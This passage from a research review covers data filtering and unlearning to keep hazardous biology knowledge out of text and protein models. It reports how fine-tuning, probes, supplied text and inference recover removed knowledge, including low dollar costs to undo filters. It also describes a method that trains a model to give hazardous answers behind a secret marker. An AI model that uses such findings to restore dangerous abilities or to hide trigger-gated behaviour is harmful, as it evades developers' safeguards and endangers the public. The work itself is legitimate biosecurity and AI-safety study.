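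### Training a topic into removable weights

Some methods keep the dangerous text in training but direct what the model learns from it into weights that a developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of the network for the topic and treats each passage according to its label:

| Passage | Weights in use | Weights that training changes |
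|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model should still work without them, because it was trained on other subjects with those weights switched off.

The advantage over filtering is that some unlabelled text on the topic does little harm. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, similar text mostly changes those weights even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000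 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared selective gradient masking with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. The masked model's loss on the related subjects was between those of the two filtered models. Masking reduced general performance slightly, by about as much as training an ordinary model with 5–6% less compute.

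Dropping only the biology articles also made the model worse at related subjects than a model trained on everything, evidently because a model learns something about medicine or chemistry from biology articles. General performance improved slightly because more of the training was on other topics. Removing a subject therefore mainly harmed performance on related subjects, as it did in the unlearning experiments.

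*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several topics at once. The model has a small removable module for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run then yields many versions of the model, such as one for biologists that includes the virology module and one for the public that doesn't.

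Like Rathi and Radford, they express a model's loss as the share of the ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With 800 million weights, filtered models predicted general text as well as the ordinary model did after 99% of its training. But when half of the labels were missing, filtered models were still at 85% on the topics that filtering was supposed to remove, while the modules lowered this to 60%.

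Roland and colleagues also compared filtered and ordinary models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models got larger, the filtered ones fell further behind on the removed topics, but not on general text or virology, which had stayed in the training data. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones gain more from text on the topic itself. This trend is tentative because they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

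### Separating recitation from what a text teaches

Memorization sinks use a similar design to remove memorized passages instead of topics. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first examined why such passages are hard to delete from an ordinary model. They repeated 100 children's stories many times during training, then tried to find and switch off the units that stored them. This damaged the model's general language ability more than deleting strings of random tokens did. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that ordinary training tends to store natural text using the same features that support general language.

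Restricting repeated text to its own set of units, as a simple form of gradient masking would, kept the rest of the network from learning from that text. The rest of the network also came to depend on those units, so deleting them made predictions worse.

With memorization sinks, every document changes the shared units during training. Each document also switches on its own fixed selection from a pool of extra units every time it appears. A document's exact wording builds up in its extra units because other documents rarely overwrite it there. The shared units accumulate lessons common to many documents. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

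In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, this closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models. So a model can lose much of its word-for-word memory and still benefit from training on the text.

Removing a text's wording from a model isn't enough to remove the dangerous knowledge in it. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that labelling text by topic instead of by document might make the approach work for whole subjects, but they haven't tested this.

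### Pushing against the topic during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a topic but doesn't make the topic harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to achieve both. They removed the documents most closely related to medicine from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. The ordinary steps in between could repair damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

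The two kinds of step change the same weights, but the training algorithm keeps a separate record of recent updates for each kind and uses it to choose the next update. In a model with 113 million weights, biology loss rose by 0.57 with separate records and by 25.6 with a shared one.

The table compares models with about a billion weights to an unfiltered model. A larger rise in loss means the model is worse on that subject. The last column shows how many tokens of medical articles it took to bring a model's loss on such articles back to the unfiltered model's level.

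| Method | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER took over 20 times as many tokens to undo as filtering alone. It also raised the medical loss far more than token filtering did, while harming biology less. But in the smallest models, DETER harmed biology more than any other method did, so its selectivity seems to depend on model size.

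Fine-tuning undid every method in the table, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. This is compatible with the finding that filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical articles.

A model can get better at predicting articles by learning their style and vocabulary. The unfiltered model in the DETER study had trained on educational web pages, and the researchers didn't fine-tune it on medical articles before setting the target. A filtered model could therefore reach the target partly by learning how the articles are written, without learning as much medicine.

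The Wikipedia experiment supports this explanation. Its fine-tuning articles had the same style as the original training data, so style gave little advantage. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens of biology to undo the filter that dropped only biology articles, compared with 13 million to undo RMU. The 85 million tokens are about 60% of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the full dataset, which suggests that the model had to learn much of the subject from scratch.

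The 20-fold difference is still good evidence that DETER makes medical text harder to learn. It doesn't show how much fine-tuning a model would need to give useful medical advice.

### Rare harmless facts in the removed documents

None of these experiments reports separate scores for rare harmless facts near the removed topic, where the theory of memorization predicts a loss. A model can't learn an arbitrary fact if the filter removes every document that contains it. If k documents contain the fact and the filter removes each one independently with probability p, the chance that it removes all of them is pᵏ.

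The table compares a fact on an unrelated subject with a fact close to the topic. For the unrelated fact, p is 8.42%, the share of documents that the word search removed. For the fact close to the topic, p might be 50%, but this figure is invented.

| Documents containing the fact | Lost if p = 8.42% | Lost if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 5 | Less than 0.001% | 3% |
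| 10 | Practically never | 0.1% |

Common facts are safe in both columns, but facts that appear only once are at risk, especially those near the topic. For unrelated subjects, p would be well below the average. Documents about the same obscure disease tend to share vocabulary, so a filter is likely to catch several of them together, and the true losses would be higher than calculated here.

As with unlearning, exam questions would not measure most of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues concede that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. They have released both filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could test them on harmless facts about outbreaks, vaccines or laboratory history and sort the results by how often each fact appeared in the data.

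Such a loss would come from wrongly filtering out harmless text, not from any need for dangerous facts. A more precise filter would keep more of the harmless documents, and token filtering could keep the harmless sentences in a document that also contains dangerous ones.

### Larger models and narrower topics

Even the largest of these models is small by current standards and was trained on relatively little text. The trends so far suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. But Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. In their tests, even a small increase in the share of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. Flagging more text compensated for poor labels but made the models worse in general.

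*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the choice of topic also matters. The effects of filtering seem to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche scientific topic or a tendency such as writing toxic text. The paper also cites a study of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which filtering was ineffective.

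Medicine and biology are broad fields, while the details that matter for a weapon may be very narrow. Results for broad fields could therefore make filtering look more effective than it would be against those details. They could also make filtering seem to remove more useful text than a narrow filter would. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in models that learn from biological sequences instead of text.

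### What developers disclose

Developers of released models reveal little about how they filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result.

In 2026, Casper and colleagues described a similar gap. Model cards, the documents that accompany a release, often omit how much data was filtered and how much compute the filtering used. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a failure like the one with gpt-oss reflects a weak filter or a limit of filtering in general.

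The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers removed duplicate passages, sexual content, and unnecessary or sensitive personal data. None of these steps targets dangerous knowledge, and the report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs.

### Whether to rely on filtering

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models. Users can remove a model's other safeguards, but they can't recover knowledge it never had. They have to find suitable text and train the model on it. Filtering also takes little compute and has so far done little measurable damage to models' abilities outside neighbouring subjects.

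A developer could still offer approved scientists a model that has the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can restore the knowledge fairly efficiently by putting the removed text back later in training. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose, although nobody has tested them in a leading model.

However, the developer has to choose the filter before training. Casper and colleagues point out that a mistake may show up only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it could mean starting again. A narrow filter may achieve little, as in Anthropic's experiment, while a broad one removes science that many people need. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, so filtering can't be the only safeguard.

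Developers or governments could use the same tools to remove other subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, notes that simple filters can delete particular facts or historical events. Altering a public dataset could also affect models whose developers didn't know about the change.

Researchers disagree about whether a model is harder to control when it lacks dangerous knowledge. In tests by Rathi and Radford, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

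*Mark, Don't Erase* reports evidence for keeping hazardous knowledge in a model. Its method trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a secret marker and to refuse the same questions without it. A model trained only to refuse turned down 97 of 166 harmless virology questions, while one that also learned the hazardous answers turned down 33. Across 24 training runs, models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively.

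Both results can be right because the tasks differ. A model that has seen almost no medical text can easily separate medicine from everything else, since anything unfamiliar is probably medical. But a model needs some knowledge of virology to separate hazardous virology from harmless virology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were indeed worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

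More selective refusal is useful only while the developer controls the model. The marker method depends on users never getting the weights, because the hazardous answers are still stored in them and would be included in an open-weight release.

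## Biological sequence models trained without virus data

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acids, so researchers can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings. A genomic language model learns from DNA, usually by predicting the next letter. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins fold, estimate what a mutation will do and design new molecules.

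The same abilities could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse such a request, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological models cannot recognize intent or refuse requests. Some developers who release their models' weights therefore rely on filtering the training data. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a genomic model trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Its developers wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences for similar reasons.

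Viruses are an example of a rare group. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, counted about 119 clusters of similar proteins from cellular organisms for every viral cluster in a standard training database. Viruses are also easier to filter than a topic in text, because databases record which organism each sequence came from and a developer can remove a viral family by its label.

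### Protein models with and without viruses

In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the most thorough test of this kind of filtering. They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each one amino acid.

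One filter removed all viral proteins, which were 0.88% of the sequences. Two narrower filters removed only the viral families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%) or humans (0.11%). The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms (4.77%).

The researchers tested three kinds of prediction:

- **Hidden letters:** how well the model fills in a missing amino acid, measured by its loss.
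- **Mutation effects:** how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.
- **Contacts:** which amino acids that are far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds, measured by the percentage of predicted contacts that are real.

The table shows how removing all viral proteins changed the results on viral proteins.

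| Weights | Rise in loss, hidden letters | Change in correlation, mutation effects | Change in precision, contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | No clear change | No material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | No clear change | No material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | No clear change | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

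Filtering made hidden letters harder to predict for models of every size, but it affected predictions of contacts only in models with at least 150 million weights, and predictions of mutation effects only in those with at least 650 million. The smaller models had probably learned too little about viral mutations for the filter to make a difference. From the smallest to the largest size, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' rose by only 0.071. The exact thresholds are uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset.

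Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins. At every size, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's, and its correlation for mutation effects stayed within 0.009. The two largest filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered ones at predicting contacts.

These averages could still hide some damage from the widest filter. The non-viral relatives it removed were about 4% of all sequences, so they would also be about 4% of a random sample of non-viral test proteins. If the average loss rose by 0.006 and all of that rise came from those relatives, their own loss would have risen by

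0.006 / 0.04 = 0.15

which is about as much as the same filter raised the loss on viral proteins at 650 million weights. The study doesn't report a separate score for them.

### Most of the loss came from one viral family

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, were about 18% of the viral test proteins. But among families with enough test proteins to compare, they accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss in the model with 3 billion weights. They were also the only family whose mutation scores clearly dropped, by 0.342. The drop was 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

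A filter can only prevent learning that would otherwise have happened, and the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses much better than any other viral family. At 650 million weights, filtering raised the loss by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 on listed viruses other than influenza A. The average increase in loss therefore overstates how much the filter weakened these models on the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral tasks, so the same filter might have a larger effect on a better-designed model.

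### The cost of undoing the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral families they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size.

Every model recovered, but larger ones needed more computation. Recovering the ability to predict hidden letters took 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations) for models with 650 million weights and 14–24 exaFLOPs for those with 3 billion. Even 24 exaFLOPs costs less than $80 in rented computing time. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects took at most 7.1 exaFLOPs, though scores on some individual mutation tests remained up to 0.136 below the unfiltered model's.

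Larger models improved faster during fine-tuning, but they started further behind and needed more computation per token. The researchers suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest sizes, however, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If that continued, restoring a model with 100 billion weights would cost only a few thousand dollars.

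Recovery seems to have involved real relearning. If viral proteins are of average length, an unfiltered model would see about 2.8 billion viral tokens in pretraining. The largest filtered model needed up to 1.3 billion to recover, nearly half as many. That is a lot of data if recovery only exposed knowledge already in the weights.

### What remained in Evo 2

Evo 2 comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, and the larger one was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi and colleagues left eukaryotic viruses out of the training data and found no correlation between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in human viruses. When they tried to make it generate proteins from such viruses, the results were effectively random. They warned that further training might circumvent this data exclusion.

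In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility on the 7-billion-weight version. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, covers viral genomes, mutation effects and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes).

Fine-tuning on viral sequences raised the average correlation for mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an ESM-2 model trained on viruses. But a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 "far too low for reliable malicious use" in their summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

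The researchers also looked for information in the model's activations without fine-tuning the model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a measured property from the activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with measured mutation effects and 0.46 with the measured virulence of influenza A strains in mice. According to the summary, the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone."

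That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probe learned from laboratory measurements of viruses, so some of its predictive ability came from those measurements. When Wei and colleagues fitted probes to Llama 3.1, a text model not trained on DNA sequences, the best correlations were about 0.10 and 0.26. Evo 2's activations clearly contain more useful information than Llama's, but the additional information could come from general knowledge of genes and proteins. There is also no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filter removed.

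In a separate test, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on other human viruses and tested whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, so fine-tuning had restored a little of the ability. The model was still much worse than a specialist tool, which scored 0.8.

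### Learning one virus from another

These results help show how much a model can infer about a group missing from its training data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the virus families that infect humans or eukaryotes, the 650-million-weight model got worse mainly on those families and hardly changed on other viruses. Feldman's theory of rare subpopulations predicts this pattern when the subpopulations have little in common.

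Bigot and colleagues suggest that larger models do well on retroviruses partly because cellular organisms have similar proteins. Those similar proteins weren't enough in the filtering experiment, where models did much worse on retroviruses even when the filter removed only viral proteins and left the cellular ones in the data.

In the fine-tuning tests on Evo 2, learning also carried over mainly between close relatives. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some species in a genus, it soon predicted a species left out of the training about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When a whole genus was left out, training on the rest of its family helped much less, and in one of two families it made no significant difference. Leaving out a single dangerous species would therefore give little protection if the data still included its close relatives.

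Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses improved its predictions much less for unseen viruses than for those in the training set. A model that guesses among the four DNA letters has a perplexity of about 4, and Evo 2 started at about 3.8 on human viruses. Fine-tuning lowered this to 2.16 on the training viruses, but only to 3.55 on unseen ones. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect bacteria gave 3.73 on the same unseen viruses, which was not significantly different. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that performance across 66 DNA and RNA models fell on unfamiliar viral groups. Training on more varied data helped more than making the models larger.

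Ranking mutations is partly a general skill that transfers to viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their most widely filtered 3-billion-weight model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the viral data added something that the other proteins could not.

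The training data included about 12,700 retroviral proteins, so removing one would probably make little difference. These results therefore don't show that the models depend on memorizing individual viral sequences. Removing them all matters because nothing else in the data takes their place, as with the 400 documents about Krakatoa. As far as the conflict argument is concerned, it is encouraging that this loss barely affected other proteins on average.

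### Why recovery looks cheaper than in language models

O'Brien and colleagues presented their filtered language models as resistant to fine-tuning, while Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering in protein models as "not durable." The two results are closer than they sound. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning the 6.9-billion-weight language model on 305 million tokens took roughly

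6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 exaFLOPs

That is less than the 14–24 exaFLOPs for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run on the language model would cost about $50. The smaller protein models took much less compute to restore, mainly because they had fewer weights and had lost less.

Much of the apparent difference arises because the studies judged filtering by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with much weaker post-training safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues measured the dollar cost of undoing it, and by that standard both filters are cheap to undo. The tests also differed: the protein models only had to match the unfiltered model's average predictions, as in the DETER experiment, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer questions.

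The larger difference is in the data. Most of the relevant viral sequences are public and already in the form a protein model needs, so the $80 estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing them. For language models, as O'Brien and colleagues argued, suitable text would be harder to get than computing time.

It is less clear how the comparison changes with model size. The share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery grew with the size of the protein models, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found with text.

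### Protecting the excluded data

If a model needs data from a viral family to predict that family well, filtering works only as long as attackers can't get that data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling access to newly created data. The lowest of its five levels covers the vast majority of biological data and imposes no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better. Approved scientists could analyse sensitive data on secure computers without taking copies away.

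The scheme can't withdraw viral sequences that are already public. It also assumes that laboratory measurements of mutations' effects are especially important for dangerous abilities. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will grow and spread. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the scheme's levels if models could generalize well enough from such limited data.

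Both filtering and access controls can hinder useful research, since vaccine designers also need models that work well on human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, because sharing data rapidly then greatly benefits public health.

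## When the missing facts are supplied or inferred

Filtering and unlearning change what a model stores in its weights. But a model can also read a fact in its prompt or work it out from other things it knows. If either is easy, users could still get a fact from the model even after a developer has removed it completely from the weights.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous-adjacent biology that was missing from the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers in the WMDP biology forget set. An expert should know each answer without the abstract, while other people should find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

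When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Similarly, the OLMo model that Merullo and colleagues edited lost many memorized facts but could still find answers in an article. Models learn to read from all of their training text, so removing one topic leaves that ability in place.

Adding circuit breaking after training helped, as models with this safeguard tended to miss the answer even when the prompt contained it. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book prompt, so the safeguard offers little protection once users have the weights. It probably also makes a model less useful to a virologist who wants help with a paper.

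The questions were easy by design, so the test shows only that a filtered model can look up an answer. Using unfamiliar material in a harder task may require more than that. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even frontier reasoning models did not fully solve a task that required learning a new structure from the prompt and then using it. But many of them did much better than open-weight models, so this limit may not last.

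### Why supplied text can undo unlearning

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that text supplied to a model is a problem even when removal is perfect. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

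Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can therefore write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can answer questions about tigers again. In symbols,

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning, and X is the material the developer wanted to remove. A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because a model that had never seen the word "tiger" could use the definition just as well.

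Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They acknowledge that filters have limits too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Users can also run an open-weight model without the filter.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result. The tiger example makes restoring knowledge look easy because one sentence supplies everything that is missing. In general, the prompt has to contain whatever the model can't recall or derive. If a procedure depends on 40 arbitrary details, the user has to find and supply all 40, and someone who can do that already has most of the procedure.

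*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that removing data from a model doesn't control what it produces. One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but did contain personal photographs in which he appears, and the model can draw something very like him.

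Removing more data also removes useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues note that a model could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, but removing all high-school chemistry would take away far too much. Controlling outputs instead requires keeping some of the knowledge, because a filter has to recognize a topic to block it.

Another of their examples is less worrying. After a developer deletes a phone number from the training data, the model might still generate it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers. But a random seven-digit number has a one-in-ten-million chance of matching, and a user couldn't tell if it did. A lucky match also wouldn't show that the model had linked the number to its owner.

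### Piecing together an unstated fact

A model can also infer a missing fact during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". A typical example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. None of the examples named the place or its country. Each known city was at least 2,000 km from the place it was paired with, and the researchers added random errors to the distances.

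After fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 examples per place, the researchers asked it which cities the labels stood for. It named the right city, such as Paris for City 50337, 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning or seeing any of the distances in the prompt. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, so it had probably identified the cities during fine-tuning.

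In other tasks, GPT-3.5 learned to state simple functions, such as x + 14, from separate pairs of inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks given to both models.

A filter that deletes every statement of a dangerous fact could therefore leave enough hints for a model to infer it. However, these experiments made inference unusually easy. The model trained on thousands of examples about the same few places, whereas hints in real training data would be scattered among unrelated documents. It could also already locate Paris, and three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models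 can infer.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a similar test in which GPT-4o first learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which chatbot had produced the examples in its training data. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

Such inferences can also be wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that five language models learned to associate two concepts whether or not one caused the other. The association leads to correct conclusions about new cases when there is a causal link and to false ones when there isn't. A user who relies on a model to fill a gap may not know whether its answer is correct.

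Some abilities survive filtering without any clever inference by the model. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A filter that judges whole documents would have kept them. Rathi and Radford also note that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without stating any knowledge of it, which makes that text hard for any topic filter to find.

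### Facts that other facts imply

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they have more chances to infer a missing fact. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as removing the information from both the written reasoning and the final answer.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, counted the ways a model could rebuild a fact, using two recent open-weight models and the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings could still infer it from knowing that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The researchers call each such set of supporting facts a path. For each model, they chose the 100 facts with the most paths. These facts had about 28 paths each in Gemma 4 31B and 32 in Qwen3.5 27B.

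A path fails if the model loses any one of the facts on it. The table gives two scores for Gemma after the researchers used NPO with a retain loss. The first is 0 if the paths are as strong as before and 1 if all of them have failed. The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answers stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 target facts | 0.39 | 93% |
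| The targets and all the supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| The targets and a small set chosen to cut every path found | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing every supporting fact worked, but it ruined the model's knowledge of related material. Cutting each path at its easiest point did much less damage but left many paths usable. This approach worked better on Qwen, where the average score was about 0.92. Even so, with 32 paths per fact, that would leave two or three usable, and one is enough to infer the fact. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of target facts to 200, the average score fell to 0.73, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a whole subject.

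These were the best-connected facts in the books, so most other facts should be easier to remove. Also, the scores measure whether a model retains the supporting facts, not how often it would combine them.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used NPO to remove facts from Llama 3 8B, training only on direct questions, then tested the model on both direct questions and questions that linked two or three facts. On a scale where 1 means that nothing in the model's answers matches the correct ones, NPO scored 0.64 on the direct questions but only 0.41 on the linked ones. Their method, which also trains the model to keep neighbouring facts, scored 1.00 on both and did little harm to the model's knowledge of other facts about the same subjects.

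Unlearning a fact can therefore extend to some of its consequences. But the chains were short, and Llama 3 8B isn't a reasoning model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark with more varied multi-step reasoning and deliberate attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

Dahal and colleagues also found that commonsense relations, such as what an object is used for, were much harder to remove than specific facts about films or people. This may be because so many other facts imply commonsense relations, or because they appear far more often in training data. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

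### Arbitrary facts and consequences of general science

Inference can restore less when the missing fact is arbitrary. The lighthouse keeper's name, for example, appears in only one document about Krakatoa. Without that document, a model might infer that he was probably Dutch and guess a common Dutch surname. If one Dutchman in a hundred had that surname, the guess would be right about 1% of the time. Further reasoning wouldn't help, because nothing else in the training data depends on his name.

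Now suppose a developer removes every statement of the temperature at which water boils on top of Mont Blanc. From the mountain's height, a model can calculate that the air pressure there is about 55% of its value at sea level. A standard formula then gives the boiling temperature T in kelvins:

1/T = 1/373 + (R/L) × ln(sea-level pressure / local pressure)

R is the gas constant, 8.314, and L is the energy needed to evaporate a fixed amount of water, about 40,700 in matching units. The result is

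1/T = 1/373 + (8.314 / 40,700) × ln(1 / 0.55) ≈ 0.0028

so T is about 357 kelvins, or 84°C. To prevent this calculation, the developer would have to remove the formula, the value of L or the relation between height and pressure. Meteorologists and engineers need all three, just as the model needed stripes for zebras.

Many scientific facts lie between these two examples. General principles might narrow the best temperature for a reaction to a range of 20 degrees, but finding the exact value would take an experiment. A more capable model might narrow the range further, so a later model may be able to derive a fact that an earlier one had to memorize. Removing such a fact would then protect less with each generation of models, even if the removal were perfect.

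### What the user gains

The open-book result may matter less than it appears to, because a model adds little if it finds harmful text with a search tool. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person can use the same tool without the model.

This reply works well for looking up a single fact, but it is weaker when the user has the text and can't follow it. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone with a recipe for a toxic molecule who asks a model to explain the parts they don't understand, or to supply one missing piece that is harmless on its own. A model that wasn't trained on the field should be worse at explaining it, but the open-book questions didn't test this.

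Practical details may also be hard to obtain. Bogen and colleagues note that a formula alone isn't enough to make a molecule, and that success also depends on what the user knows. A detail that is neither published nor derivable hinders an attacker whichever model they use, since an unfiltered model never learned it either. Removal makes more difference for details published in a few obscure places, which an unfiltered model may have memorized but a user might never find.

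A model's ability to use supplied text can also help legitimate research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The provider could then correct or withdraw a document without retraining the model. This arrangement works only while the provider controls the model, since anyone with open weights can connect them to any database.

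Circuit breaking would interfere with reading the database, so the provider would probably need a separate version of the model without it for vetted scientists. That version could look up information about virology but would not have been trained on the subject, which may not be enough for serious research.

### Where removal works best

The value of removing a fact therefore depends on what could take its place:

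| Kind of fact | Harmless example | What could replace it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary and hard to find | The lighthouse keeper's name | Only the document that contains it | Large |
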